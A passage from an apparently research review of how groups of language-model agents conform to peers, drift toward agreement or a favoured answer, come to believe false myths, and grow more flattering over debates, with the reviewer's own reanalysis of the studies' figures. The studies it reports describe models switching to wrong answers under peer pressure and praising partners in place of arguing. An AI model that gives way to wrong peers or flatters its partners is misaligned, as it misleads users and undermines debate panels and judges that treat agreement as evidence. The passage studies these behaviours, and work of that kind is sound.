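Later models still move toward their peers' answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on three sets of questions and found that each additional wrong peer increased the share of answers that switched. One correct dissenter in an otherwise wrong group lowered this share by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 16.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A single dissenter also made people less likely to conform in Asch's experiments, but the paper attributes the effect in models to what the dissenter wrote rather than to the break in unanimity.

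Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model to fill the blank in ten sentences, such as "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ____", and repeated each question 100 times to see which words the model used and how often. They then offered each model two of these words, or one of them and a word it had never used, along with two unrelated fillers. The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

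With ten other participants, the share of choices that went to the group's word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes used that word unprompted. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. In the first condition, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average shift of 22 points, and increasing the group from five to ten made little difference.

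This design deals well with random variation because it compares 100 answers with 100 others. It also rules out second thoughts, since every trial is a new conversation with no earlier answer to reconsider. However, several words can complete these sentences equally well, so going along with the group often doesn't make a model's answer worse. The zero for far-fetched words suggests that the newest models resist clearly worse answers. Ten sentences are too few to tell whether these models would also resist a plausible wrong answer to a hard question. The study doesn't include unattributed lines either, so repeated text could again explain part of the shift.

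### What persuades an agent

Hao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of an argument matters by showing a model one peer that favoured a wrong answer and varying what the peer wrote. The generic text in the third row below contained phrases such as "a reasonable and appropriate choice" but did not address the question.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
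| Only the wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. The team selected questions on which GPT-4o had already been easy to mislead, so these rates are not typical, and the differences between the rows are more informative. A specific argument persuaded all three models more often than generic text did. Its content therefore probably matters, although it was also about 100 tokens longer. The generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely.

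In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) to see when and how a peer's message takes effect. In each debate, three copies of the same model discussed questions about facts, moral choices and safety. In a control, the agents answered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's messages.

To find out when an agent chooses its answer, the team forced it to answer after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers in a debate, 65.4% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed in the control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The reasoning that an agent writes after reading its peers is therefore often an explanation of a choice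 it has already made. The agent may still have taken its peers' arguments into account, since a model also processes an argument while reading it.

The arguments did have an effect. Batra and colleagues measured the change in

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where X is the agent's previous answer, Y is the peer's, and p is the probability that the model gives each. In Qwen, a message with only the peer's answer raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. A message with only the reasoning raised m by 1.31, which multiplies them by about 3.7. This may overstate the role of argument. The team removed only the line that stated the final answer, and the reasoning above it will often have made the answer obvious.

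The team also varied how it described the peer. Changing a poor track record to a strong one raised m by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing an ordinary member of the public to a professor raised it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 respectively. The team could read the peer's status fairly reliably from Qwen's activations, even though status barely affected Qwen's answers, so a model could probably tell the two descriptions apart without acting on the difference.

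Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model reads earlier parts of a text, from reaching the peers' messages. This removed all of the peers' influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way. Tracing influence through attention alone would therefore miss part of it in models built like Qwen.

### When yielding is rational

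So far, yielding has looked like a fault, but an agent that learns that others disagree has learned something. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the agent and its peers are each right with probability q, independently of each other. If k peers favour answer B and the agent alone favours A, the odds that B is correct are

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{k-1}$$

provided that A and B were equally likely beforehand. With q = 0.7 and three peers, the odds are about 5.4 to 1, so B is correct with a probability of 84%. The agent should switch, even if it has read no arguments. A low conformity rate is therefore not always a good sign, and a benchmark in which the peers are always wrong penalises a policy that would often be sensible.

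The calculation assumes that the peers answered independently. If the second and third peers had copied the first, their three answers would count as one, and the probability that B is correct would drop to 50%. Economists call it an information cascade when people keep following those before them and their choices stop adding information.

Copies of one model raise a similar problem even before they communicate, because they share their training and many of their errors. When they disagree, the majority mainly shows which answer the model gives most often. Following the majority helps if an agent has made a random slip, but not if the model has a misconception. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer on 80% of attempts, and one agent in a group of four gives the right one. At least two of its three peers will disagree with it about 90% of the time, and if it follows them, it will replace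 a correct answer with the model's usual mistake.

The agents of Hao and colleagues did somewhat better than if they had only counted how many peers gave each answer. When the same number of peers agreed with them, agents that were wrong adopted a correct peer's answer in 33.1% of cases, while agents that were right adopted a wrong one in 24.4%. They had seen only their peers' answers, so they must have treated them partly as suggestions to check. But among the wrong agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no correct peer to learn from. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 77.35% of the time after full reasoning, and the figure was the same after the agents had reconsidered alone. Reading each other's reasoning used 57% more tokens.

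Batra and colleagues estimate how much independence is left in a group of three:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly. The three agents are equivalent to one independent voter if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1), and to three if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0). On questions that the agents had initially disagreed about, groups that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, while groups whose agents reconsidered separately were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

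This loss of independence had little effect on accuracy. After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and the gain of 0.5 points for Llama was within the margin of error. The larger effect was on groups that started out wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, against 54% and 43% without communication. (A majority can be two agents or all three, and groups that were unanimous from the start would raise all of these figures.)

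In many of these groups, a majority vote would have been wrong with or without the debate. But a two-to-one split is at least a sign that the answer may be unreliable, and debate often replaces that split with agreement. This matters because debate systems and panels of model judges treat agreement as evidence, as *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) points out.

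## Drift toward a favoured answer, and how it builds up

In DeGroot averaging, a group's average stance stays the same as long as every agent has the same total influence on the others. Groups of language-model agents often drift to one side even when all agents have equal influence, so part of the drift must come from the underlying model.

Two biases can push a group toward one answer. Assent is a tendency to agree with whatever statement the group is discussing. Preference is a tendency to favour a particular answer, however the statement is worded. If a group discusses "Governments should abolish the death penalty" and drifts toward agreement, either bias could be responsible.

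### Negating the statement

To distinguish the two, researchers can repeat the discussion with the opposite statement, "Governments should not abolish the death penalty". Assent would push the group toward agreement again, while a preference for abolition would now push it toward disagreement. If the two biases simply add up, the drifts on the two wordings give the size of each:

$$a = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

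Here $d_1$ is the drift toward agreement with the original statement, $d_2$ is the drift toward agreement with its negation, $a$ is assent, and $p$ is the preference for the original statement. If a group's average rises by 0.5 on the first wording and by 0.1 on the second, assent is 0.3 and preference is 0.2. A researcher who used only the first wording would overstate the preference for abolition by a factor of 2.5.

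Several teams have run versions of this test. Brockers and colleagues tested opposite wordings and found that DolphinMixtral sometimes moved toward agreement with both. They call the two biases "agreement bias" and "topic bias".

Chuang and colleagues had groups of GPT-3.5 agents discuss a true and a false version of each topic. On a scale from −2 to +2, the groups drifted by +0.52 on the true versions and −1.33 on the false ones. The formula above gives a preference of 0.93 points for the truth and an assent of −0.41, so these groups were, if anything, slightly inclined to disagree with whatever they discussed.

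Half of the questionnaire used by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues is reverse-worded, so a tendency to agree with statements can't explain a drift toward one side in their experiments. They found that agents' loss of their assigned stance during discussion differed between the six models tested.

### Debates about the Ship of Theseus

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test on whole groups in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. They used the ancient puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part over time. The question has no correct answer that a model could have learned in training.

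The team simulated groups of 140 agents built on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, with stances from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). At each step, the program picked two agents at random. One, the "opponent", argued for its stance. The other, the "discussant", accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and the program adjusted the discussant's stance by one point accordingly.

In one scenario, 20 agents started at each of the seven stances, so the average stance was 3. Some groups discussed the statement that the ship remains the same, and others discussed the statement that it becomes different. In both cases, the disagreeing and neutral stances soon disappeared and the group came to agree with the statement. Copies of the same model therefore endorsed two contradictory claims. A preference for one answer would have led one set of groups to agree and the other to disagree, so the bias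 toward agreeing must have been stronger here.

The preprint attributes this result to agreeableness and sycophancy. The journal version published later that year, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), rejects that explanation. It describes lopsided persuasion, in which agents are more likely to accept an argument if it favours the statement under discussion.

The acceptance rates in the preprint help decide between the two. Mistral agents accepted an argument more often the more strongly their opponent agreed with the statement, and they tended not to accept even mild disagreement. That doesn't look like sycophancy, which would make an agent yield to whoever is talking to it. Llama agents accepted almost anything, including arguments from opponents who strongly disagreed, which looks much more like sycophancy.

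But yielding to everyone can't make a group drift. Suppose one agent is at 1 and another at 5. If the agent at 1 is the discussant and accepts, it moves up to 2, and if the agent at 5 is the discussant and accepts, it moves down to 4. The program is equally likely to choose either, so on balance the average stays the same. The Llama groups did drift, so their responses must have been somewhat asymmetric, even if the asymmetry was small compared with their general willingness to accept. The journal version therefore explains the drift better, even for the model that seemed to yield to everyone.

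New arguments probably account for little of the persuasion. When the groups started polarised, only about 22% of the sentences that Mistral opponents wrote were unique. Hu and Qu found that repeated assertions can change small models' answers even without a speaker, and repetition may have had a similar effect here.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, extended the experiment to networks of 100 agents, mostly built on Llama 3.1. When agents from opposite sides meet, the one that disagrees with the statement is more likely to change its position than the one that agrees, a bias they call "agreement drift". They distinguish it from sycophancy because it depends on which side the message supports rather than on whom the model is addressing.

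When half the agents started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree", the group moved to the agreeing side within 20 to 40 iterations, unless the two camps had almost no contact. The camps were the same size, so majority pressure cannot explain the result.

The team then made the camps unequal. When 70% of agents strongly agreed at the start, the group reached consensus on agreement in 20 to 30 iterations. When 70% strongly disagreed, disagreement remained the dominant view but never became unanimous. The outcome evidently depends on both majority-following and agreement drift, since majority-following alone would have produced symmetric results, and drift that always overrode the majority would have led both groups to agree.

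In another condition, the agents also learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The Llama groups with 70% disagreeing did move toward moderate agreement, and groups built on Gemma 3 drifted toward agreement more strongly than the Llama groups. Without the information about neighbours, Gemma agents largely kept their stances, according to a later version of the paper. But when Llama agents were linked only to their own camp and knew their neighbours' opinions, disagreeing agents moved toward an agreeing opponent in 83% of encounters, while agreeing agents moved toward a disagreeing one in 100%. These percentages may rest on few encounters, because the two camps rarely met in this setting, but they don't fit the paper's claim that moves toward agreement were more likely at every level of segregation.

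All of these groups discussed the statement that the ship is still the same, never its negation, so the experiment can't distinguish assent from a preference for "same". The 2025 results make assent more plausible, though they come from other models. Some of the asymmetry could also come from a link between the words "agree" and "accept", because each opponent opens its message by stating how far it agrees with "the provided reasoning conclusions", and the discussant then has to write ACCEPT, REJECT or IGNORE.

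The rules of the simulation also amplify the drift, because an agent that rejects an argument moves one point away from its opponent. Suppose disagreeing agents accept 80% of the arguments from the other side, agreeing agents accept 40%, and both reject the rest. The average movement per encounter is then:

| If a rejection... | Disagreeing agent | Agreeing agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the stance unchanged | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
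| moves the stance one point away | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

In this example the rule doubles the drift. It also makes the agreeing agents more extreme on average, although they accept 40% of the criticism they hear. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a version without the rule. They also used only one network for each level of segregation, and the first version of the paper describes a single simulation per setting.

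### How a small drift adds up

A bias that is barely noticeable in one exchange can determine where a group's opinions end up, because it recurs every round. How far they drift depends on whether the bias stays the same as opinions change.

Suppose stances run from 0 to 1 and m(t) is the group's average in round t. The simplest assumption is a constant push b:

$$m(t+1) = m(t) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m(t) = m(0) + tb$$

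until the average reaches the end of the scale. With b = 0.03, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after 20 rounds and 1.00 four rounds later.

Alternatively, the model may pull the group toward a particular value c, closing a fixed fraction k of the remaining gap in each round:

$$m(t+1) = m(t) + k\,\bigl(c - m(t)\bigr), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m(t) = c - \bigl(c - m(0)\bigr)(1-k)^t$$

The pull weakens as the group approaches c and reverses if the group overshoots. This makes c an attractor, an end state that groups approach from many starting points. The table compares the constant push with a pull toward c = 0.80 that closes 10% of the gap per round.

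| Round | Push, from 0.30 | Push, from 0.60 | Pull, from 0.30 | Pull, from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In both cases, the starting point eventually stops mattering. Under the constant push, the two groups stay exactly 0.30 apart until one reaches the end of the scale. Under the pull, they move closer together from the first round, and neither becomes extreme.

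The push and the pull are easy to confuse in an experiment where every group starts low, because both raise the average. They would be easier to tell apart in a group that starts at 0.95, where the push would raise the average to 1.00 and the pull would lower it toward 0.80.

### Fitting the pull to real discussions

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested how well a pull of this kind describes actual discussions. They simulated networks of 30 agents that posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and scored each post between −1 and +1. They then fitted several equations to some of the discussions and used them to predict others. The fullest linear version is

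$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_s\, x_i(t) + \lambda_n\, \bar{x}_i(t) + \lambda_0\, x_i(0) + \lambda_c\, c$$

Here $\bar{x}_i(t)$ is the average opinion of the agents that agent i can read. The four weights add up to 1 and determine how much the agent's next opinion depends on its current opinion, its neighbours, its first opinion and a fixed opinion c that all agents share. Without the last term, this is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. In another version, agents give more weight to neighbours with similar opinions.

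Adding the shared opinion c improved the predictions far more than any other change. It reduced the error in the predicted average by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen 3. The reductions for Gemma 3 were mostly in between, but on climate change its error rose slightly. Adding the first opinion or the preference for similar neighbours made little difference. The shared opinion barely improved predictions of how spread out the opinions were, so it mainly explains where a group's average opinion ends up, not whether its members agree.

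These are the fitted values across the three topics:

| Model | Shared opinion c | Weight of c | Weight of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.004 to 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The weight of the first opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the program reminded agents of that opinion whenever they wrote a post. For Llama on gun control, the first opinion had a weight of 0.038, c had a weight of 0.289, and the value of c was 0.85. According to the equation, groups that start with averages of −0.5 and +0.5 would settle at about 0.69 and 0.81 respectively, a difference of 0.12.

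Yazici and colleagues found something similar without fitting a shared opinion. Their groups reached a consensus that differed from the DeGroot prediction and depended little on the agents' initial opinions.

The shared opinion may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement is under discussion, rather than a belief about the topic. It was positive in all nine combinations of model and topic, which could result from either this tendency or a preference for one side of each topic. Repeating the discussions with the opposite statements would help distinguish the two, but Probine and colleagues didn't do this. They also warn that the fitted term for the shared opinion, c, may partly reflect the prompts and the scoring method. For example, if the method rated all posts slightly too high, c would be too high as well.

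An equation with no term for neighbours also predicted surprisingly well, and it had the smallest error for several combinations of model and topic. Much of the drift may therefore occur without social influence. But the agents always read other posts in these experiments, so only a control with no discussion could show how far they would have drifted alone.

Nasim and Fay (2026) found that the drift also varies with the topic in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, a study of rival campaigns. One campaign agent argued for a claim and another argued against it, while a network of agents with personas exchanged written opinions. The researchers tested eight claims, ranging from false to well supported, and also ran the same network without a campaign for each claim.

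Stances drifted in these baseline runs too, by amounts that varied substantially between claims. On some claims, the baseline drift accounted for a sizeable part of what had looked like the effect of a campaign. If support for a claim rises by 0.30 with a campaign and by 0.20 without one, for instance, the campaign can claim credit for only 0.10. The groups also consistently lost diversity without a campaign, whether or not their average moved much. (The agents still read each other in the baseline runs, so this is not a no-discussion control.)

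With the baseline removed, the remaining changes matched the evidence for a claim more closely than they matched the campaign agent's assigned side. Some campaign agents had not argued for their assigned side at all, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence. This suggests that agents favour accurate claims both in what they accept and in what they will argue.

### Groups that come to believe false claims

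In other experiments, groups have drifted away from the truth. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, first measured how single agents respond to a peer, then used the measurements to simulate large groups. The study used eight small open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 statements, of which 15 are true, 15 are common myths (such as that bats are blind), and 15 have no settled answer.

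In each exchange, the model is given a conversation in which it appears to have already estimated the probability that the statement is true. It then receives a message such as "Another participant said: 'My estimate is 80%'" and gives an updated probability. Dhayalkar calculates the average answer from the next-token probabilities, which avoids random variation from sampling.

The agent's first answer and the peer's estimate each take one of seven values between 5% and 95%, and the peer's message has four wordings. With 45 statements, this gives 7 × 7 × 4 × 45 = 8,820 exchanges per model. A control with no peer message, in which the model only reconsiders its estimate, adds 315, so the total for eight models is 73,080.

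If an agent averaged its first estimate with its peer's, its answer would always fall between the two. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of answers fell outside this range. Most of these went in the same direction the model took when it reconsidered alone, so they can be explained without an unusual reaction to the peer. Without them, the share of answers outside the range is 4% to 13% for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest.

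Dhayalkar also reports that 5–24% of updates moved away from the peer and calls this "active repulsion". Here too, some of the movement may come from the model reconsidering the question rather than reacting to the peer. For example, a model that apparently put 35% on a myth may drop to 30% after seeing a peer's estimate of 65% because it reconsidered the myth.

The next table shows the average change in the two agents' mean probability after an exchange, and what happened when Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds.

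| Model | Drift on true statements | Drift on false statements | Simulated groups mostly believed the false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | No |
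| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | No |

The two smallest models drifted upward by almost the same amount on true and false statements. Dhayalkar takes this as a sign of assent, since a model weighing evidence would treat the two differently. This inference is reasonable but weaker than the negation test, because the false statements are all popular myths and a model could have absorbed some of them as facts. Testing a negated myth, such as "Bats are not blind", would have separated the two explanations.

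Simulated groups can give wrong results if the measurements behind them are misleading, so Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. On false statements, the groups ended at an average probability of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.47 for Mistral-7B. The Mistral groups were therefore closer to undecided than to rejecting the false statements. The Qwen2.5-3B groups rejected the false statements, but they also ended below 0.5 on the true one, so they were sceptical in general.

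Dhayalkar explains the false beliefs by assuming a constant push. If each exchange raises the average by b, a group will eventually become certain of a false statement, no matter how sceptical it was at the start. This explanation works for the two smallest models but not for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, whose average drift on false statements is slightly negative. A constant push of −0.025 or −0.015 would lead these groups to reject the false statements, but 83% and 88% of their simulated groups came to believe them.

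Dhayalkar notes the negative values and describes them as close to zero, but doesn't explain why the groups moved up. The likeliest reason is that the push isn't constant. Suppose a group's average changes by the following amounts in one round (the numbers are invented):

| Current average | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

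The mean of these seven changes is about −0.014, but a group that starts at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 still rises until it reaches the point between 0.65 and 0.80 where the change is zero. The mean is negative because of the large drop at 0.95, which these groups never reach.

Dhayalkar's average also includes exchanges that are poor evidence about these groups. In more than half of them, the two agents were at least 30 percentage points apart, a gap that becomes rare once a group has started to converge. The average covers 15 false statements and four wordings, but the real groups used only the neutral wording and discussed only two of the statements: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that people use only 10% of their brains.

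Wording has a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B groups ended at an average of 0.76 across true, false and unsettled statements when the simulated peers used neutral wording, but at 0.48 when the same peers said they were certain.

The effect of the starting point also fits a pull toward a favoured answer better than a constant push. Dhayalkar compared groups that started at averages of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each 0.10 of difference at the start shrank to about 0.02 to 0.05 after 30 rounds. Under a constant push, the full 0.10 would remain until the groups reached the end of the scale. A pull that closes 2–6% of the remaining gap to the favoured answer in each round would produce roughly the observed differences.

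Dhayalkar recommends testing a model in pairs before using it in a group, by measuring its drift on known false claims. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B would pass this test if it used only the average drift. A better test would measure the drift separately at each level of belief and look for the level at which it changes from positive to negative.

In all of these exchanges, agents sent each other a number and no reasons, so the groups that came to believe the myths did so without hearing bad arguments for them. We don't know whether good arguments would have stopped them. We also can't infer much from these results about current frontier models, which are far larger. Dhayalkar also varied the network, which had little effect on the final average.

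### Group size and tipping points

A systematic push also competes with random variation, which matters less in larger groups. Suppose each exchange raises every agent's stance by 0.005 on average, but individual changes also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 rounds, the push has added 0.10 to the group's average. If the agents vary independently, the random part of the average has a standard deviation of

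$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\frac{20}{n}}$$

where n is the number of agents. This is 0.26 for three agents, 0.08 for 30 and 0.03 for 300. About 35% of three-agent groups would therefore end lower than they started, despite the upward push, compared with 11% of groups of 30 and almost no groups of 300. An experiment with a handful of agents could easily miss a bias that would decide the outcome in a large population.

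Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) make the number of agents the central variable in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Most of the experiments described so far each kept this number fixed, but it ranged from two to 140 between experiments, so differences between their results may partly reflect group size.

Influence between agents can also magnify a bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) presents a mathematical model, inspired by statistical physics, of when a group locks into a biased decision. The paper reports biased consensus in realistic tasks, including investment recommendations and language models acting as judges. It identifies randomness as one factor in whether such a consensus forms.

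A textbook model from the same branch of physics shows how this can happen. Each agent chooses A or B, and m is the share that chooses A minus the share that chooses B. Agents lean slightly toward A by an amount h, they tend to follow the group, and T measures how random their choices are. The group is stable when

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m + h}{T}\right)$$

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 (all choose B) and +1 (all choose A). With a weak bias of h = 0.05 and very random choices (T = 2), the group settles with about 52.5% choosing A. When choices are less random (T = 0.8), an agent on its own would choose A only 53% of the time, but a group that starts evenly split ends with about 89% on A. The increase from 53% to 89% comes from agents following each other.

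This model has a second stable state at T = 0.8, with only about 21% of agents on A. A group ends up there if fewer than about 36% choose A at the start. Groups that start above that tipping point move to 89% on A. The starting share therefore has a lasting effect, unlike under a constant push or a pull toward a single value.

The Llama groups in the Ship of Theseus debates behaved similarly. They moved from an even split to agreement, but disagreement stayed dominant when 70% of the agents strongly disagreed at the start. If there were a single attractor, both sets of groups would eventually have reached the same position. To tell a tipping point from a slow pull toward agreement, researchers would have to run the groups with disagreeing majorities for much longer and start others at several splits between 70/30 and 50/50.

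## The rise of positive tone over a conversation

Tone drift is a change in tone over the course of a conversation. High average positivity across a whole conversation doesn't establish that the agents became warmer, because they may have been equally friendly from their first message.

### How positive agents are on average

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chats between agents with chats between people. The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each agent received a social role and a topic, and the agents took turns in a simulated chatroom. The human chats came from two datasets in which paid online workers talked in pairs, either about articles they had read or while playing characters from short descriptions. The team scored 178,824 messages from agents and 319,816 from people with VADER,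 a program that uses a word list to measure sentiment.

Messages from all eight models were more positive than messages from people, except that OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from one of the two human datasets. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were less positive than the other six. Agents also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did.

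The size of the gap is hard to interpret. VADER's score is computed from the sum of a message's word values, so a long message with many mildly positive words scores higher than a short one with few. If the agents wrote longer messages than the online workers, length could explain part of the difference. Strangers paid to chat may also be more or less polite than people arguing about something they care about.

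Bian and colleagues suggest that agents amplify each other's optimism in a reinforcing cycle, but they report no sentiment scores by turn. An average can't show whether tone rose during a conversation, because a conversation that stays at 0.6 has the same average as one that climbs evenly from 0.3 to 0.9. They also found that chats between Llama-3.1-8B agents were more positive as group size increased from 5 to 32. That would fit a reinforcing cycle, but the larger groups could also have been more positive from the start.

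### Twenty turns of debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured tone at every turn of debates between pairs of agents. The pairs debated 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each, with one agent supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The debates involved seven models, in self-play and in 17 mixed-play pairings.

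The instructions told each agent that it "intrinsically" believed its side and asked for thoughtful contributions to an online forum. They didn't tell it to win or to hold its position. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then scored every message. These are the averages over all conversations:

| What the judge scored | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message (−1 to +1) | 0.279 | 0.688 |
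| Positive tone | 0.156 | 0.479 |
| Negative tone | 0.311 | 0.128 |
| Rebuttal | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Elaboration of an earlier point | 0.156 | 0.354 |
| Appeal to logic over feeling (−1 to +1) | 0.411 | −0.188 |

The scores for positive, negative and neutral tone add up to 1 for each model, so they can be read as shares. The negative share was twice the positive share at the start, but by the end the positive share was almost four times the negative share. The averages of Bian and colleagues could not show this rise in positive tone over time.

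The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Agreement, early to late | Positive tone, early to late | Flattery, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.35 to 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 to 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.35 to 0.17 |
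| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 to 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.35 to 0.15 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.19 to 0.17 | 0.40 to 0.28 |

Agreement rose for all six models. Positive tone rose steeply for GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Qwen, less for Claude, and hardly at all for Grok, and it fell slightly for Nemotron. Flattery, meaning praise of the partner or of the conversation, rose for GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Qwen and fell for the other three. Nemotron agreed with almost everything from the beginning, in a mostly neutral tone. A study of only Grok and Nemotron would have found almost no rise in positive tone, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models are tested.

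A separate emotion classifier shows a similar split, which makes it less likely that the judge mistook agreement for warmth. The classifier's gratitude score rose from 0.013 to 0.183 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.007 to 0.107 for Gemini, but barely changed for Grok and Nemotron. Claude is a partial exception, because its gratitude score rose about as much as Gemini's even though its messages contained less flattery by the end.

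### Where each model ends up

Ko and Geiping argue that each model has its own attractor. They converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the result reflected how agents wrote more than what they wrote about. Self-play conversations began in a shared region of this space and then moved apart, and each model's final messages clustered in a separate region. This also happened when the agents had no assigned side, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places.

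Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages, and Ko and Geiping read any value above 1 as separation. But for any two groups of points,

$$\text{average squared distance} = D^2 + W_A + W_B$$

where D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are their spreads. Dividing by $W_A$ gives more than 1 even if the centres coincide, and two samples from the same region would score about 2. Four of the eight models in this comparison score below 2. (The eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in shorter self-play.) Another test in the paper supports separate regions, but only modestly. Final messages grouped by model better than chance would predict, with a score of 0.066 on a scale where 1 means tight groups far apart.

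An attractor should also make conversations on different topics more alike. From the first turn to the last, the spread between topics shrank by 40% for Gemini, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen, but grew by 31–51% for GPT-4.1 nano, Grok, Claude Haiku and Nemotron, and by more for Claude Opus. The three model families whose conversations became more alike also warmed most in tone. In one GPT-4o mini conversation about medical marijuana, the agents ended by repeatedly calling each other's commitment commendable, praise that was not specific to the topic.

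### Unequal pull between partners

When two different models debated, their final messages ended up closer together than the two models' self-play messages, by 23.6% on average. The figure ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini. To find out which partner had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

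Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the embeddings of A's and B's final messages in self-play, and $m_A$ is the embedding of A's final message when it debates B. α is 0 if A has not moved toward B's usual end state and 1 if it has moved all the way there.

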